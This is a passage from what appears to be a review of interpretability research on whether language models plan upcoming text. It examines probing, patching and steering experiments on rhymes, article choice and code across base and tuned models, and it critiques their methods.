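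They tested only tuned models. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. The score was close to 0.6 for Qwen3 8B and 32B and stayed below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models. With four equally common animals, guessing would score about 0.25.

They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model read the first prompt, they replaced the last token's hidden states at all layers with those from the second prompt, then let the model write its continuation. If the last token's states determined the animal, the model should have written the second prompt's animal.

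It did so in less than 10% of cases for every model tested. In more than 70% of cases, the animal didn't change. So the probe could often read the animal from states that had little influence on the choice of animal.

Even the few successes may be partly due to chance. Replacing the states forces the model to begin with the first token of the other continuation, which could change the animal by itself. If the animal changed in 30% of cases and each of the other three common animals was equally likely, the model would produce the one from the other continuation in 10% of cases by chance. This calculation is rough because both percentages are upper limits for the real results, but it suggests that many of the matches could occur without a transferred plan.

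Llama 3 8B responded to the swap more than the Qwen models did. Hanna and Ameisen also note that several features might determine the animal together, in which case an intervention would have to change all of them. The swap covered every layer but only one token. If the model also represented the animal at other positions in the prompt, it could still have used those copies at later tokens.

A simpler possibility is that the model chose a fox only when it had to name an animal, based on the original story's first sentence, "Mia and Dad were busy polishing their car", which was still in the context. The probe could have detected the same association between the story and the animal at the end of the prompt. Its success from the second measured layer onwards fits this explanation, because an association between a few words probably takes little computation.

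To test whether the model uses stored copies of its choice or chooses afresh, researchers could replace the states at every position after the story's first sentence, including the whole instruction. If the animal then changed as predicted, the choice was in those states, but if it stayed the same, the model was probably choosing from the story itself. Tests of a shared outline would need the same precaution, since the question also stays in the context.

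### Comparing base and tuned models fairly

Most of these results are for either a base model or a tuned one, not both. GPT-J is a base model, while the main ParaScopes results and the animal swap come from tuned models. Only the blueprint study and Dong and colleagues probed both versions of the same models.

In both cases the tuned models did better, but Dong and colleagues had to prompt the two kinds differently. They gave tuned models an instruction in their usual chat format and gave base models worked examples, such as two short questions with answers before the question about the oceans. In the story task, the examples featured an owl, a rabbit, a puppy and a squirrel, which may have influenced the base models' choice of animal. They also selected the four most common animals separately for each model. The base models' weaker results could therefore come from less regular answers or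 a different set of animals.

Hanna and Ameisen compared base and tuned versions of Qwen3 more directly, using sentences where the correct grammar depends on a later word. When the choice was between "a" and "an", base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters were slightly better than tuned ones at producing "an" where it was needed. When the choice was between "is" and "are" before the answer to a small subtraction, only the tuned models learned to use "is" reliably, even though the base models could do the subtraction. They attribute the difference to training data, since the first task resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning puts more emphasis on mathematics. Tuning therefore doesn't improve anticipation on every task, at least over a distance of one word.

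Looking for an outline in hidden states raises a problem that these tests avoid. If a model answers the same question a hundred times, its hidden state at the end of the prompt is identical each time. That state can't reveal which answers will mention sleep, because the random sampling that makes the answers differ happens later. At most, it can contain the points that nearly all the answers share, or the probability of each point.

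For answers sampled at random, Dong and colleagues suggest training probes to predict a distribution instead of a single label. For outlines, such a probe might find that a base model's state contains good information about many possible outlines, each with a low probability, while the RLHF model's state contains one outline with a high probability. The base model would then look less organised in the diagrams of anchor spans without having less information about what could come next.

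To compare the models after the first sentence, we could give both the same partial answers, half of them written by the RLHF model and half by the base model, and train probes on each model's hidden states to predict which points come later. A third model that reads only the text would provide the baseline. If probes on the RLHF model's states predicted the later points of RLHF answers better than both the baseline and probes on the base model's states, the RLHF model's states would contain information specific to how that model continues. We could conclude that the base model settles on an outline early in each sample only if its states showed the same advantage on its own answers.

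## Whether anticipated content shapes the text before it

Most experiments that look for planning by altering a model's hidden states use rhyming couplets, because the first line sets the rhyme that should end the second. If a model chooses the rhyming word early, changing that choice should also change the words before it.

### A rabbit or a habit

Most of the other experiments build on one in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). According to Maar and colleagues, Lindsey's team had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The team examined the model with a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model's computation and splits it into features, which are similar to a sparse autoencoder's latents.

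Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break before the second line. Without intervention, Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, and "like a starving" suits an animal but not a habit. This result fits backward planning as well as forward planning.

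The researchers also inserted a representation of "green", and Haiku ended its line with that word, although it doesn't rhyme. Insertion is weaker evidence than suppression, because the model might never have formed that representation on its own.

Maar and colleagues object that the Haiku study's evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so nobody outside the company can repeat the work. The later studies use open models, but not all of them are independent of the Haiku study. It shares one author with the paper by Maar and colleagues and another, Ameisen, with the paper by Hanna and Ameisen.

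### Steering towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Suppose we want a model to rhyme with "light" after a line that ends in "wing". The method averages the model's hidden states at the end of 85 lines with "-ight" words and 85 lines with "-ing" words, then takes the difference:

v = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

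While the model read a new "-ing" line, the researchers added v to its hidden state at one token and one layer. They didn't intervene while it wrote the second line. They tested 20 pairs of rhyme families, with 20 new first lines per family and 50 completions of each line.

Given the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two versions differ from the third word on, well before the rhyme.

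In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the original one. It did much worse only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team used the layer and position that worked best for each model and pair of rhymes.

The team then tested backward planning by having each model fill in the last word of the second line without seeing the first. Without steering, all 23 models chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. With steering, they chose words from the new family at a similar rate.

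This is the broadest evidence of backward planning, but topic could explain some of it. "Light", "night" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound, so a vector made from lines that end in such words probably carries some of their meaning. A second line about brightness would often end in "light" even if the model had not planned the rhyme. The chance baseline uses other rhyme families, which have different typical topics, so it doesn't control for this effect. Steering between rhyme families with matched topics would be a stricter test.

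Steering towards a particular word was harder. In a small experiment with "night" and "light", steering changed the probability of the target word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. These models seem to settle on a sound more readily than on a specific word such as "rabbit".

### The last word and the line break

Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model, typically in the lower layers. But making the hidden state of "wing" resemble that of "light" may only change the rhyme cue, which the model could look back at when it generates the rhyme, without having stored a plan. Steering at the line break leaves the hidden state of the last word unchanged, so an effect there is harder to explain this way. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

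In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied the two positions by patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". While the model completed the "fright" version, they replaced its hidden state at one position with the state from the "fear" version. In one successful case, the model continued with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

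They used five such pairs and 20 completions per pair on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The table shows how often the rhyme changed as intended when they replaced the states at all layers:

| Model | Replacement at the last word | Replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

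At the line break, the rate was 7% or less in every model except Gemma 3 27B. Yet probes could decode the upcoming rhyme there in the largest model of each family, so most of these models hardly used the information they had.

In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the last word's state changed the rhyme in the early layers but stopped doing so around layer 30, when replacing the line break's state began to change it. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, which copy information between positions. Changing only what these heads copied from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions. Replacing the whole state at the best layer produced it in 63%, and changing randomly chosen heads never did.

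This is good evidence that one open model copies the rhyme to a new place before it starts the line and then relies on the copy. The sample is small, though, and success at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs. The experiment also counted only the final rhyme. Its prompts already contained the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so it provides little evidence about whether the model chooses those words to prepare for the rhyme.

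The other models may still plan. A model could attend to the first line after writing a word or two of the second, choose an ending, and write the rest of the line to suit it. Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 9B. Two of its attention heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second, but mostly affected the next word near the end of the second line. In four examples, changing only the output of these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the model's preference between two continuations.

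Gemma 3 27B can also rhyme using either the last word or the line break. It still rhymed well when the team blocked later tokens from reading one of them, but failed when they blocked both. An intervention at one position can therefore miss a plan if the model has a copy of it at another position.

### Rhymes without preparation

Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in Qwen3. They had models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters complete 985 couplets, and the largest rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. They then identified features for rhyming sounds at the end of the first line, suppressed those for the original rhyme and amplified those for another.

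The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words in between also changed, by more than random sampling alone would explain. This is reasonable evidence of forward planning, at least for the sound.

To test whether the changed words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered line, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce that rhyme after either line, although the steered line should have made it easier to reach. When they stopped steering, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even after the steered words.

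They also worked out how the larger models find a rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line end make the model attend to the end of the first line, and it uses the sound there to choose a rhyming word. When the researchers amplified these features early in the line, models above 0.6B rhymed more than two tokens sooner than usual. On this account, the model writes most of the line before the rhyme has much influence.

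Nainani and colleagues found no planning when they gave the carrot line to the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no latent met both of their criteria. The latents for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the team classified the line as improvisation.

### Why the couplet results differ

The models differ in their ability to rhyme, which tends to improve with size. A model of 2 billion parameters may improvise where Haiku plans. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B made almost no use of the line break, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B did use it.

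The studies also intervened at different positions. Lindsey and colleagues found the model's plan at the line break and did not analyse the last word before it, while Maar and colleagues got their most consistent results from that word. Both groups can describe their result as control over a planned rhyme, but changing the rhyme cue in the line's last word is easier than changing a choice the model has already stored.

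The interventions also differed in strength. Ma and Rui patched in hidden states that the model had produced itself. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the new rhyme's features by 7 and the original's by −3. Strong steering can force a word into text that doesn't suit it, as they saw when they steered stories towards a chosen word. Their search for rhyming features also missed some, so parts of the original rhyme may have survived. Either problem could hide backward planning that occurs in normal writing.

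The tests of preparation also differ in whether the model can see the first line when it fills in the last word. Maar and colleagues removed that line, whereas Hanna and Ameisen left it in place. After "Soaring above bathed in a golden", most readers would guess "light". If they could also see that the previous line ended in "wing", they might choose "ring". The same words could therefore pass the first test and fail the second. Removing the first line better measures what the words themselves prepare for, provided that the topic isn't responsible for the result.

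The definition of planning used by Nainani and colleagues requires a latent that points to one particular later token. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 represents a rhyme through separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. A similar plan in Gemma 2 2B could fail to meet that definition, and Nainani and colleagues did find latents for sounds among those that produced "habit". They studied only one couplet, so their result is little more than a counterexample to the idea that every model plans rhymes as Haiku does.

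### One word ahead

The clearest evidence that models choose earlier words to fit later ones comes from shorter spans of text. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The smallest models always continued with "a". The 14B model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases where the expected word, such as "accountant", required it.

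At the word "is", the model had active features for "accountant". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Amplifying random features didn't help. Neither zeroing nor amplifying the relevant features had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the usual choice and needs no special preparation.

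The "accountant" features might have favoured "an" simply because the two are similar in the model's output layer. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the intervention while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of the original effect must pass through later features, including some that promote "an".

Their second task shows that a model can work out an answer without fitting the earlier words to it. When the prompt reduces two dogs to one, the model should write "there is 1 dog". Small models worked out the number correctly but tended to write "there are 1 dog". Larger models chose the right verb, and the features for the number again helped produce that choice.

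This ability didn't extend to every kind of grammar. In Spanish, no model recognised more than 60% of the nouns that need "la", and interventions had little effect. Results were better on ten Chinese sentences with measure words, which must suit the noun that follows. When the researchers swapped in another noun's features, the smallest model produced the intended measure word in 20% of cases and the best model in about 52%.

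Maar and colleagues got a similar result from questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering at the end of the question shifted both the noun and the article in all 23 models. But a steering vector computed from such questions may also encode the article, so it could change "an" to "a" directly rather than through the noun.

A follow-up with Gemma 3 27B suggests that anticipated content can shape the text before it. For questions such as how many keys remain, steering from an answer of 1 towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number. Steering from 3 towards 1 changed both the verb and the number about 9% of the time. In one favourable example, steering produced "is" in 93% of completions and "1" in 58%. Writing "is" into that kind of prompt by hand never produced "1", so the steering vector must sometimes carry the number as well as the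 verb.

Hanna and Ameisen also looked for signs that models prepare for a word a few words ahead. In some couplets, a feature for the final word was active before the model wrote that word. They amplified such features while models continued fragments of children's stories. Amplifying the feature for "night" changed one continuation to "She saw a cat in the night", and amplifying the one for "dream" led to "a recurring dream". In the 14B model, only 10% of outputs contained the word, remained coherent and changed the preceding text to suit it, and the share was lower in the smaller models.

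### Base and tuned models

If RLHF or instruction tuning taught models to plan, base models should lack the planning mechanisms found in their tuned versions. Nainani and colleagues tested this most directly, using the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B on short Python tasks. Of the first 60 tasks the tuned model solved, their procedure could classify the model's behaviour in 24, finding planning in 13 and improvisation in 11.

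In one task, the model had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by the second item. Python counts from zero, so the correct code refers to position 1. When the model was about to write a comma, a latent for the later "1" was already active. Suppressing that latent made the model close the bracket instead, so the code never specified what to sort by.

The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks (54%). If its six failures had been spread at random over the 24 tasks, all six would have been planning tasks only about 1.3% of the time. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, but the planning tasks may have been harder.

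The selection also favours the tuned model. The team chose only tasks that this model solved, so it had to score 100%, and the base model could at best match it. Choosing tasks that the base model solved could have reversed the gap.

Nainani and colleagues report that the base model still planned in many cases, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they examined two failures closely. When asked to compute a tetrahedral number, it had latents for the "2" in the correct formula but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus sign gave the correct formula. When asked to arrange digits into the largest possible number, the tuned model planned to sort them, while the base model planned for the token "max", the start of a variable name, and never sorted.

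The team concludes that tuning refines planning and doesn't create it. The repaired formula is a striking example because it suggests that the base model had a useful plan but followed a worse one. However, the team took the latents for both models from a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model, which could have missed any new planning features that tuning created. This biases the comparison towards the team's conclusion.

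Features that aren't plans may also meet the criteria. In the tetrahedral task, the earliest latent classified as planning for the "2" is at the word "find" in the instructions. Suppressing this latent changed the program, but the latent can't have held a plan for that particular formula, because the model processes text from left to right and the instructions specify what to find only after that word.

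Maar and colleagues cover more models, with 11 pairs of base and tuned versions. Qwen3 32B had no open base version. The tuned models generally rhymed better, and steering tended to change more of their next-token predictions. They also responded more to steering on questions that either of two nouns could answer, but there was no clear difference on questions that strongly suggested one noun. Maar and colleagues think tuning may boost planning, and cite the blueprint paper by Li and colleagues in support.

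Their planning measures all rise with rhyming ability, though, so a base model that often fails to rhyme will score low even if it plans ahead in the couplets that do rhyme. A fairer comparison would use only couplets where both versions rhyme reliably. Steering at the line break also worked in both the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so whatever makes that position useful in these two models was there before tuning.

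The base models that Hanna and Ameisen tested were slightly better than tuned ones at choosing "an" and worse at choosing "is". This comparison measured only the models' outputs, so it doesn't show whether base and tuned models use the same features.

These results make it unlikely that tuning is the source of short-range planning, though tuning could still make planning more reliable or more frequent. They can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because each study compared a base model with a finished tuned model and not with the stages in between.

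### From a phrase to several paragraphs

These plans span only a few tokens, whereas an outline has to guide an answer over hundreds. The rhyme that Ma and Rui studied came eight tokens after the line break on average, and in the sorting task the "1" came eight tokens after the comma.

Planning a long text differs from planning a rhyme in more than distance. A couplet's first line sets the sound the model needs to match and remains available while it writes the second, and a single word can complete the rhyme. A question about stress doesn't indicate in the same way that a section on sleep should follow one on exercise. The model could also write the sleep section in many ways, so a plan for it would need to represent its subject and its place in the order rather than a particular word.

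Planning mechanisms also seem to be task-specific. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan task by task, starting with tasks that are common in training and matter most for reducing loss. A model that can prepare for a rhyme may therefore be unable to prepare for a section on ethics. A chat model might also have learned to plan long explanatory answers but not couplets, since it writes such answers much more often.

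None of the four studies of open models intervened on a plan for a paragraph or a whole document, and Ma and Rui call for tests on prose. Researchers could start by adapting the steering method used by Maar and colleagues. They could collect answers that discuss costs two paragraphs after a given paragraph break and others that discuss ethics there, and average the hidden states at the break in each set. They could then add the difference between the two averages to the hidden states for a new answer and check whether the later section and the paragraph before it change.

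The vector might represent the general topic of money instead of a plan for a section on costs, just as a rhyme vector in the couplet studies may represent a topic. The model might also recover the original outline from the question or an earlier paragraph, as Gemma 3 27B can recover a rhyme from either of two positions. The researchers would therefore have to intervene at the question and the earlier paragraph too.
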